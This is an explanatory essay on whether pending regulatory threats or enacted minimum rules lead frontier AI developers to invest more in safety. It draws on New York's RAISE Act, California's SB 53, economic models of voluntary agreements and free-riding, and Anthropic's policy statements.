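# Pending regulatory threats and enacted minimum rules as drivers of corporate safety effort

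## What a regulatory threat and a minimum rule each ask of a firm

A company may spend money on safety because a law already requires it to, or because it hopes that good conduct will keep a law from passing. Economists have modelled the second motive since the 1990s, mostly in polluting industries, though it also appears among derivatives dealers and home appliance makers. Both motives now matter to legislators writing rules for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators can pass a modest law today, or keep open the possibility of a stricter one and let companies work to avoid it. People who want safer AI disagree about which approach leads companies to make more effort.

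New York's RAISE Act, which the state senate passed on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes, 2025), is a concrete example of the disagreement. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred the largest developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through crimes that a model commits on its own. It also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor did not decide on the bill until December.

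Suppose that in those months a developer has a model nearly ready, and its safety staff want to delay the release for eight weeks while outside specialists test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The delay would be expensive, but testing this carefully and publicly would strengthen the argument that New York doesn't need the ban.

The final law does not include the ban, which had already been removed by 11 December, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) called the governor's proposal a complete rewrite, although legislative leaders won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill. She approved the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier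 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Suppose the same developer has another model and faces the same eight-week test. The amending bill from the New York State Senate requires it to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside testers, but the developer decides what to write about each. The act therefore requires eight weeks of outside testing only if the developer promised them in its framework. The maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million.

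A defender of open threats would say that the developer had better reason to run the test in 2025. Someone who favors minimum rules could agree and still reply that the developer could have announced the test that year, waited for the bill to die and then cancelled.

### The terms

*Safety effort* is what a firm spends or gives up to reduce the harm its products or operations may cause. It includes engineers' time, an eight-week delay, and a profitable feature left out. A published promise to delay counts only once the firm keeps it.

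A *regulatory threat* is a prospect of binding rules that a firm believes its own conduct can avert, delay or soften. A developer convinced that a bill will pass regardless of its conduct does not face a threat in this sense, because it has a rule to prepare for but no reason to behave well in the hope of stopping it. An *enacted minimum rule* is a binding legal requirement that sets the least a firm must do. *Beyond-compliance effort* is safety effort above what the law requires, and the *ceiling effect* is the claim that firms stop at the legal minimum once it is set.

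*Forestalling* is a firm's voluntary action meant to prevent or weaken a law. The standard example is Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental commitments that the American chemical manufacturers' association required every member to accept. The association created it after toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s. The economist Thomas Lyon, in the magazine *Regulation* (2003), writes that one of its main aims was to hold off government intervention. Lyon distinguishes forestalling from ordinary lobbying because the firm actually changes its performance, which shifts the starting point of the political contest.

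Much voluntary effort has other purposes. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont offered to stop making ozone-depleting refrigerants by 1999. The offer encouraged tighter international rules, and DuPont, the leader in substitutes, gained the most from them. AI developers' motives are similarly mixed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use technical safety work to resist oversight, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2024 cited how new evaluation science was as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. An outsider cannot tell from voluntary effort alone which kind of law, if any, a firm has in mind.

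Many economists call forestalling "preemption", but in American AI policy that word usually refers to *federal preemption*, in which Congress passes a statute that displaces state law. This can happen without companies changing their conduct. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal frontier AI bills as of 4 December 2026, none of which would displace stronger state laws.

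### How a firm chooses its effort

A firm that seeks only profit takes a safety measure when it expects to gain more than the measure costs. The gain can come from lower expected penalties, a smaller chance of a costlier law, and a better reputation. Rivals' conduct affects all three. Some managers also care about the harm itself, which makes them more willing to act, with or without a law.

Safety effort can cause delays and take up managers' attention as well as cost money, so accountants' figures are a poor guide to how firms behave. Lyon describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at one site by 37 percent while saving the company $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, but none accepted.

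The expected penalty is the chance that an enforcer catches and pursues a violation, multiplied by the cost of the sanction. Fines may be the smaller part of that cost. Under the RAISE Act as the senate passed it, New York's attorney general could also have sought an injunction, and an order stopping a release could cost a large developer far more than $10 million. The amended act's section on violations provides only for civil penalties.

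The threat of a costlier law influences a firm's effort when the firm believes that the law might pass and that its own effort changes the law's odds or content. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a formal model to show that a higher probability of regulation can raise or lower an industry's voluntary effort.

Reputation is harder to identify as a motive. Firms that do more than the law requires often hope to please customers and employees, but the political scientist Neil Malhotra, in an article for Stanford GSB (2019), cites evidence that consumers watch prices and care little about corporate responsibility. Malhotra suggests instead that firms exceed the rules to reduce political support for stricter ones. If he is right, part of what looks like concern for reputation is a response to a regulatory threat.

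A regulatory threat usually applies to a whole industry, so each firm would prefer that its rivals make the effort needed to avert it. Dawson and Segerson (2003) analyse this free-rider problem in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. Competition can also reduce effort directly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when one AI laboratory weakens its standards, others have a market reason to follow.

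In an invented example, the eight-week test costs $20 million, and the strict law would cost the developer $400 million if it passed. If careful testing across the industry cuts the chance of passage from 50 to 40 percent, the developer's expected loss falls by $40 million, which is more than the test costs. If the developer tests alone and cuts the chance by only two percentage points, it gains $8 million, which is less than the test costs. Now suppose the weaker law replaces the threat, and the developer considers skipping a test it promised in its framework. If there is an even chance that the attorney general finds out and wins the maximum first fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, so fines alone would not make the developer run the test.

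Different figures could easily reverse this result. Skipping the test would be ruinous if a statute specified it and let a court block the release, and a developer would have no need to forestall a bill that everyone expects to fail.

A regulatory threat works mainly through the chance of a costlier law. It may also affect a firm's reputation, because the hearings and press reports that accompany a bill draw attention to firms that behave badly. It does not change current penalties or stop a rival from doing less on safety. It can also make lobbying more attractive, and a firm that can defeat a bill cheaply has less need to improve its product.

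An enacted minimum works through penalties, but only for the conduct it covers. If it binds every large developer, a careful one also no longer loses ground to rivals by doing what the law requires. Its effect on safety effort above the minimum is uncertain. Passing a modest law may satisfy the public and so reduce the threat of a stricter one, or the threat may persist. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, so New York's developer still has stricter laws to try to forestall. It is unclear how seriously the developer takes these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

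A regulatory threat can also have a ceiling effect. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) found in a model of corporate disclosure that firms mostly reveal just enough to deter regulation. A firm may therefore do only what the law requires under a minimum rule, or only enough to deter legislators under a threat. Which level is higher depends on how strict the rule is and how much it takes to deter the legislators.

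### Why raw comparisons mislead

For several reasons, comparing firms under threat of regulation with firms under an enacted rule does not reliably show which group did more for safety.

Threats are strongest where harm is most visible. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed the Bhopal disaster. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited that summer's incidents with AI agents as a reason to legislate (ARI 2026). A developer that tightens its controls after such an incident may fear a law, but it may equally be embarrassed, or its engineers may have learned something. Crediting the threat with all of the change would therefore overstate its effect. Pollution data can lead to the opposite error. If pollution breeds activism, strong threats will coincide with high emissions, and threats will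 look ineffective. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, faced this problem because they measured the threat in each American state by membership of conservation groups, and they acknowledged that toxic releases might affect membership. Their two-stage method replaces the raw membership figure with one predicted from other variables, so its reliability depends on the choice of those variables.

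Laws also tend to codify what firms already do. New York's amended act states that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. High compliance with such a law is therefore weak evidence that it raised effort. But the law may still have had an effect even if firms' behaviour did not change, because they might otherwise have reduced their effort. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier voluntary commitments and cited competition as a reason. Voluntary programmes are similarly hard to evaluate because firms claim credit for what Lyon calls "anyway" reductions, which they would have made regardless.

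Most of the readily available evidence on AI developers consists of documents, which do not show how much effort a company puts into safety. Two companies can publish nearly identical frameworks and spend very different sums on carrying them out. California's frontier AI law does little by itself to close this gap between stated policy and effort. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe a standard. Checking whether companies do what their documents say requires separate investigation, such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which examined 15 companies that made pledges in 2023.

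Firms also choose whether to volunteer, so those that do are not a random sample. *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion* presents a model in which firms with high compliance costs volunteer early to win lenient treatment later, and may perform worse once regulation arrives. Alcoa, by contrast, could cut emissions at low cost. It reduced its greenhouse gases by 22.5 percent from a 1990 baseline and then testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. If effort falls after a law passes, firms may have settled at the legal minimum, or they may no longer have a reason to signal.

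A firm can face an enacted rule and pending threats at the same time. California's law has applied to large developers since 1 January 2026, when New York was still rewriting its own law and Congress was considering others. A test that a developer ran that February could have been partly a response to all of them.

### Four positions and what divides them

Some would leave the threat unresolved, reasoning that voluntary effort depends on how likely legislation looks, as Segerson and Miceli argue in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. Others would enact a minimum rule now, arguing that competition alone brings up the laggards too slowly; *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. A third group favours binding standards stricter than current practice, including *technology-forcing standards*, which set a deadline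 for meeting requirements that existing technology or practice cannot yet meet. A fourth prefers a *general duty* to keep risks acceptably low without a list of prescribed measures, similar to the "duty of care" that senators were debating, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

These camps disagree about facts as much as values. The first factual question is whether threats lead firms to make safety efforts they would not have made anyway. If they do not, the case for leaving the law unwritten fails. The second is whether firms stop at the minimum once a rule sets one. If they do, a weak statute could be worse than none, and the case for a high minimum, or for a duty with no fixed minimum, becomes stronger.

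A regulatory threat can end when a bill dies in committee, but statutes can also lapse, lose their funding or be preempted by federal law.

The hardest question may be whether modest laws will be expanded. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had hoped companies' voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong. New York's amended act lets a new state office write further reporting rules and, from 2028, requires it to report each year on any changes to the law it recommends. CSIS, however, sees the same modest state laws as a possible model for a federal statute that would displace them.

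## The case for leaving the threat unresolved

A legislature can sometimes get more safety effort by holding back a strict bill than by passing it. A statute often makes every firm take the same measures, whereas a firm acting on its own can look for the cheapest way to reduce a given harm. A firm that expects to lose heavily from the law should be willing to spend part of that amount in advance to avoid it, and it can get more safety for the money because it chooses how to spend it. Thomas Lyon adds in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), a *Regulation* article on voluntary environmental programmes, that activists lose little by waiting. If the industry's effort disappoints them, they can still press for a law with the political resources they have saved.

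### Bargaining over a law that may pass

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a polluting firm negotiate how much pollution the firm will cut. If they agree, the regulator does not seek legislation. If they don't, a law passes with a fixed probability, p.

Each side compares the deal with what would happen if the talks failed, in which case the law would be enacted with probability p. The firm therefore accepts any agreement that costs it no more than p times what the law would cost it, and the regulator accepts any agreement worth at least p times the law's benefits. Segerson and Miceli report in the 1997 version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that with a single firm some agreement always suits both sides.

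*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows in a similar model that this holds even if the law is no more wasteful than voluntary action. Each further cut costs the firm more and benefits the public less than the last, so both sides prefer a guaranteed moderate cut to a gamble between a large cut and none.

A more probable law generally leads to a larger agreed cut. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed. With several firms, free-riding makes an agreement less likely.

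### A worked example

Suppose a developer can voluntarily supply e units of safety effort at a cost of 0.6e², so ten units would cost it 60. A pending bill would also require ten units, but by prescribed methods that raise the cost to 100. Assume for now that if the developer acts voluntarily, the bill will not pass.

The developer will then spend up to p × 100, so the most effort the threat can produce is the value of e at which 0.6e² equals p × 100. The law would deliver ten units if it passed, so the regulator can expect p × 10 units from refusing a deal. If the regulator cares only about the number of units, it will accept no fewer than that.

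| Chance that the law passes | Most the developer will spend | Most effort it will supply | Least effort the regulator will accept | Cost of that minimum to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 5.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 9.1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 12.9 | 10 | 60 |

A threat with an even chance of becoming law can therefore produce nine-tenths of the effort the law would, even if the law is never passed. Above p = 0.6, it can produce more than the law would. These figures assume the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer makes the offer instead, it proposes about p × 10 units and keeps the savings. At p = 0.5, it supplies five units at a cost of 15, though it would have paid up to 50.

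The claim that a threat can outdo the law holds only if the law is wasteful. If the bill let the developer choose its own methods, ten units would cost 60 with or without the law, and the threat could produce at most 4.5 units at p = 0.2, 7.1 at p = 0.5 and ten at p = 1. The case for leaving a threat open is therefore stronger against a bill that prescribes particular tests than against one that sets a goal and lets firms decide how to meet it.

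### Deterring a campaign

Segerson and Miceli take the chance of a law as given, while Maxwell and colleagues model where it comes from. In the first stage of their model, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, consumers, who buy the product but suffer from the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much more the firms must cut. In the third stage, the firms produce and sell their goods.

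To campaign for stricter rules, people have to find out how the pollution affects them, agree on what to ask for and pay for lobbying. They do this only if they expect the gain from stricter rules to outweigh the effort and money involved. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by doing less than a law would require, provided they do enough that the remaining gain isn't worth campaigning for.

Firms here deter consumers from campaigning by making them better off, whereas economists usually study deterrence among competitors, such as when an established company tries to keep a rival out of a market by making entry unprofitable. The firms over-invest, cutting more pollution than they would if nobody could campaign. Consumers would also benefit from the cuts if they campaigned, but each further cut benefits them more if they don't.

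How much firms do voluntarily depends on what it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is so high that consumers would never campaign, firms do nothing. As it falls, firms have to do more. If it falls far enough, forestalling a law through voluntary effort may become so expensive that firms give up and fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for consumer advocates could reduce voluntary effort. They also favour letting firms coordinate their voluntary cuts, which reduces free-riding.

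This result is uncomfortable for advocates of AI safety. More members, money and expertise make a campaign more credible, which should lead developers who still hope to avoid a law to put more effort into safety. But past some point, developers may decide that a law is coming whatever they do, and so lose that incentive.

### When uncertainty helps

Lyon and Maxwell simplify the model to study firms that cannot predict their opponents. Cutting pollution by z costs the industry z² and gives an environmental group a benefit of z, so the best cut for society is 0.5, which a law would require. The group pays k to start a campaign, after which the law passes with probability ρ. To prevent a campaign, the industry must voluntarily cut at least 0.5 − k/ρ.

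If k = 0.05 and the law has a 15 percent chance of passing, the industry can prevent a campaign with a cut of 0.17, which costs less than risking the law. At 50 percent, it would need a cut of 0.4. The industry does nothing, because that cut would cost 0.16 and the expected cost of doing nothing is only 0.125. At 80 percent, it acts again, with a cut of 0.44. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action may therefore come early in the life of an issue, stop for a time, and resume as legislation approaches.

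In their simulation, uncertainty about how much campaigning would cost the group can also lead the industry to cut more. Suppose the law has a 90 percent chance of passing once a campaign begins. If the industry is almost sure that the cost is 0.17, it cuts 0.32. If the cost could be 0.12, 0.17 or 0.22, with about equal probability, the average is the same, but the industry cuts 0.37 because it no longer wants to risk facing the lowest-cost group, which is the most determined.

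With an average cost of 0.05 the effect reverses, and the cut falls from 0.45 to 0.39. The most determined group could now campaign for free, and only a full cut of 0.5 would deter it. The industry therefore gives up on deterring that group and cuts just enough to deter a reluctant one. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that a group firms expect to stay quiet gains by being unpredictable, while a group likely to act gains by making its intentions clear.

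This result supports open threats only in a narrow case. The uncertainty that raised effort was about whether anyone would start a campaign, and the law was very likely to pass if someone did. The simulation gives no reason to think that a bill unlikely to pass would work as well.

### Rules written too early

Legal scholars give a different reason for waiting, that legislators may not yet know what to require. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, examines ten cases in which lawmakers pressed firms, professions or public bodies to change their conduct or face legislation. Some of the threats were explicit, but a threat can also be implicit or merely anticipated. Firms usually know more than lawmakers about their own activities, and they can revise their practices faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A threat makes use of that knowledge by leaving firms to work out how to meet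 lawmakers' demands. It also reduces the cost of enforcement.

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, similarly defends regulators' use of warning letters, speeches and private meetings instead of binding rules. Wu limits the argument to industries that are changing rapidly, such as those built on a new technology or business model, and thinks informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled. Early on, an agency that makes a formal rule risks creating a law "likely to last a long time based on poorly developed facts". If it does nothing, the public has no say while the industry takes shape.

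One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to use the applications they chose. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls.

Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a changing industry well. If New York had written the eight-week biological weapons test into law in 2025, it would have had to choose a method and a pass mark for models that did not yet exist. Amodei objected to early legislation in 2024 out of the same worry. But Wu's reasoning supports threats only while the facts are unsettled, and someone has to decide when that period has ended. It also assumes that an agency already oversees the industry, and the pending federal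 bills on frontier AI would have to create one.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues that an agency short of facts has options besides threatening and doing nothing. It can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start drafting a rule and abandon it if it proves unnecessary. The telecommunications commission opened an inquiry into internet access three years after Powell's speech, and Brito asks why it could not have started there. A threatened company may also have little protection. Madison River paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the commission had lacked the authority to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a much larger provider.

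Halfteck shares this concern and, after setting out the advantages of threats, argues against them. A lawmaker who gets results by threatening legislation avoids a vote, a possible veto and review by the courts. Halfteck thinks the long-run damage to democratic government outweighs the gains, and concludes that the best domain for legislative threats is "an empty set". *Legislative Threats* instead proposes a statute aimed at outcomes or risks, with delayed and conditional implementation and an expiry date. Such a law would keep some of the flexibility of a threat, but legislators would have to pass it.

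### What the threat depends on

Even if we set aside the democratic objection, the models predict effort only under demanding conditions. One is that firms must believe the law might pass. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, report that lobbyists began planning its defeat a month before Clinton took office, and that a coalition of 1,400 lobbies helped to kill it by June. The administration then turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes. Johnson & Johnson joined several of these programmes, mainly for the technical help they offered.

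A harsher bill is not necessarily a stronger threat, because it gives firms more reason to fight it. In the 2000 model, Lyon and Maxwell assume that a pollution tax is less likely to pass the more the industry would lose from it. In the worked example, if doubling the law's cost to 200 halved its chance of passing, the developer would not be willing to spend any more than before. Lyon points out in *Regulation* that the prospect of a subsidised voluntary programme gives an industry even more reason to fight, since it rewards the industry for defeating the bill.

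The firm must also believe that its own effort will reduce the threat. The worked example assumed that acting would defeat the bill. If acting only reduced the bill's chance of passing from 50 to 25 percent, and gave the developer no head start on complying, the developer would spend at most 25 and supply 6.5 units instead of 9.1. Effort can also make a law more likely. DuPont's offer to give up ozone-depleting refrigerants showed regulators that replacing them would cost less than expected. That suited DuPont, but a developer hoping to avoid mandatory testing might hesitate to prove that testing is affordable.

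The case for leaving the threat unresolved also depends on safety effort lasting. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because firms have built them into their production technology. Many AI safety measures are easier to undo. For example, a developer has to repeat the eight-week test for each new model.

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, drops the assumption that firms' promises are binding. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and any law comes after a delay. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the future law, including the cost of lobbying against it. A firm that cares little about future costs may sign an agreement to gain time. Glachant finds that such agreements never reach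 the best level for society, but can still do better than a law weakened by lobbying.

The government must also be willing to hold back. In a negotiated agreement the regulator promises restraint, but Fleckinger and Glachant note that a firm that acts unilaterally receives no such promise. Maxwell and colleagues' model needs no promise because consumers stay out of politics once a campaign is no longer worth its cost to them. That restraint ends if campaigning becomes cheaper or the public learns of a new danger. When a developer faces bills in several states and in Congress, no sponsor can promise restraint on behalf of the others.

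### Giving up a better law too cheaply

Even if all these conditions hold, the public may get a poor bargain, as the low offers in the worked example suggest. Those offers are for a regulator that counts only units of effort. A regulator that also counts the firm's costs could settle for far less. If each unit is worth 12 to the public, the law's ten units are worth 120, or 20 after its cost of 100. An even chance of that law is worth 10, which the developer can match with about 0.9 units of voluntary effort. Because the law is wasteful, the developer is eager to avoid it, but the regulator is also less eager to pass it.

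A firm can also weaken the threat before bargaining starts. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can work harder to get the law passed, and does so as long as the likely gain justifies the effort. If the firm has already cut some pollution, there is less to gain, so the regulator pushes less and the firm negotiates under a weaker threat of legislation. They find that early voluntary effort makes society worse off in this case, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. When they let the regulator influence the law's strictness instead of its chance of passing, early effort doesn't affect welfare.

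Maxwell and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, consumers can still campaign for a law after an industry makes voluntary cuts, and if they did, they would end up with less pollution and spend less on lobbying than if the industry had done nothing. If they choose not to campaign, they must be at least as well off as if they had, so they are better off than if they had campaigned against an industry that had made no effort. This follows only if lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

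However, the consumers' gain may be money and time saved on politics, while pollution stays above the level a law would have set. As organising costs approach the point at which consumers would never campaign, the voluntary cuts shrink towards zero. The result also covers only people who could have joined the campaign. A biological weapon made with help from an AI model could harm people in countries with no influence over New York's legislature, and their losses would not affect the bargain.

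The official making the deal may not have the public's interests at heart, either. Hansen (1997) found that voluntary agreements could raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature a veto over these agreements lowers that risk but doesn't remove it.

A defender of open threats can reply that the ideal law is the wrong comparison because it may never pass. Legislators often have to choose between a modest law now and some chance of a strict one later. Suppose they could enact a minimum of four units today, and that firms would then do exactly four. If the strict law has a 50 percent chance of passing, the threat yields between five and 9.1 units, so waiting is better even when the developer bargains hard. If the chance is 20 percent, the threat yields between two and 5.8 units, and waiting is better only if the regulator bargains well.

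## The case for enacting a minimum now

The bargain described so far involved a single developer. When several developers face the same bill, each can free-ride on the others' safety efforts, and supporters of a minimum rule start from this problem. They argue that a rule covering every developer stops rivals from undercutting a careful one and binds laggards who ignore good examples. An enforcer can also investigate and penalise breaches, and a legal duty continues to apply after politicians lose interest.

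### Who pays to avert a law

Dawson and Segerson model an industry whose regulator sets a limit on total emissions. The regulator leaves the firms alone if they meet the limit voluntarily, and otherwise taxes every firm's emissions at a rate just high enough to meet it. Each firm chooses whether to join a group that shares the necessary cuts equally. Nobody can hold a firm to its choice, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

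Their example has two firms, but the same formula works for five. Each firm emits ten units and earns 100, and cutting z units costs it z². The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 50 to 40, which would take a tax of 4 per unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut two units at a cost of 4, pay 32 on the eight units it still emits, and keep 64.

| Firms that join | Units each of them cuts | Profit of a firm that joins | Profit of a firm that stays out |
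|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 88.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 93.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 96 | – |

A firm acting alone would earn nothing, so it would rather pay the tax. Two firms would earn 75 each, more than the 64 they would earn under the tax, and neither would leave because that would bring in the tax. A group of three would not last, because any member could earn 100 instead of 88.9 by leaving and letting the other two make the cuts. So two firms join and three free-ride. Dawson and Segerson prove more generally that the only stable agreement that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as under the tax. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that free-riding does not necessarily get worse as the industry grows.

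The public gets the full ten-unit cut either way, but the two firms spend 50 on it, whereas five firms cutting two units each would spend 20 in total. It may also happen that no firm joins, since none gains by going first. Dawson and Segerson think firms might be expected to avoid that outcome, because none does worse under the agreement and some do better.

Suppose a law required each firm to cut two units, without a tax. Every firm would earn 96. The two firms that would have joined the agreement would gain 21 each, and the three free-riders would lose 4 each. A company that already spends heavily on safety can therefore have a selfish reason to want a law.

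If the regulator threatened this cheaper law instead of the tax, no firm could free-ride on an agreement, because a group of four would earn less than the 96 that the law allows. But the firms would also gain nothing by acting voluntarily. The cost of the tax makes two firms willing to act while the rest free-ride.

### Rivals and laggards

The model probably overstates how well voluntary agreements would work among AI developers. Dawson and Segerson assume that pollution control costs too little to have much effect on output and prices, but a developer that delays a release by eight weeks may lose customers to a rival. Pollution also adds up across firms, so a deeper cut at one plant makes up for a shallower one elsewhere. But if two developers are twice as careful in testing whether their models can help with biological weapons, the other three developers' models are no safer.

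Anthropic (2025) made the competitive argument when it endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It wrote that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would give them a level playing field with mandatory disclosure. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, also used the phrase "level playing field" about the bill in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

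In February 2026, Anthropic also cited its rivals' conduct when it dropped a commitment to pause development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that developers face a collective-action problem, in which any that slows down alone falls behind. But they think a company that believes this should push for stronger regulation, and that Anthropic did so less than its own reasoning implied it should.

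Anthropic has long hoped to improve its rivals by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this "race to the top" works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. This should work best on companies that compete for the same people and care about the same reputation, while other developers can ignore it. Amodei accepts that example is not enough, because one company's defection could endanger the public even if most frontier companies operate safely (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

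Developers could also try to bind one another. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The letter added that such an agreement would not replace government action. One possible reason, suggested by the five-firm example, is that the firms most in need of restraint may gain the most by staying out.

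### Penalties and political attention

When a firm breaks a voluntary promise, the regulator in Glachant's model can only go back to the legislature and wait. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can pursue civil penalties straight away. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who reveal serious dangers, so the state has some way to learn about breaches.

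In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic David Karpf (2026) applies this point to outside evaluators. Amodei had compared METR, an independent organisation that monitors Anthropic, to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. By that standard, SB 53 is weak because its maximum penalty is $1 million.

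A threat of regulation fades if legislators turn to other issues, whereas a statute stays in force unless they assemble the votes to repeal it. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled before Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Stanton asked two professors of public policy what would happen next. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now work with Democrats on AI safety, while Steven Cohen of Columbia expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed. A developer that bases its safety effort on the chance of a federal law has to revise its estimate after each such political change, but the election did not change its duties under SB 53.

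### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines legislation based on several of these arguments. Developers would have to publicly disclose serious incidents and assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company and check that its safety practices work as described.

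The other two elements would slow the technology down. A developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period allows a rare comparison between what a company will do alone and what it says it would accept as a rule for everyone. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment, but has proposed a longer one for all companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's current wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. This difference is consistent with the prediction of the level-playing-field argument, although proposing a longer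 wait requires little of Anthropic until Congress acts.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He doubts that officials could avoid contested decisions about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak. But he would rather give officials the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

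Amodei wants the federal statute to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of voluntary frameworks in 2023, also hoped they would become a floor for regulation, but thought they might be the best anyone could get if political will proved weak.

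### Minimums that the industry will accept

A legal minimum based on existing practice may be very low. Karnofsky has observed that regulation can much more easily require what AI developers already do than what none of them does yet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it acknowledged that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm. They also replaced a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally with a requirement to send the state confidential summaries.

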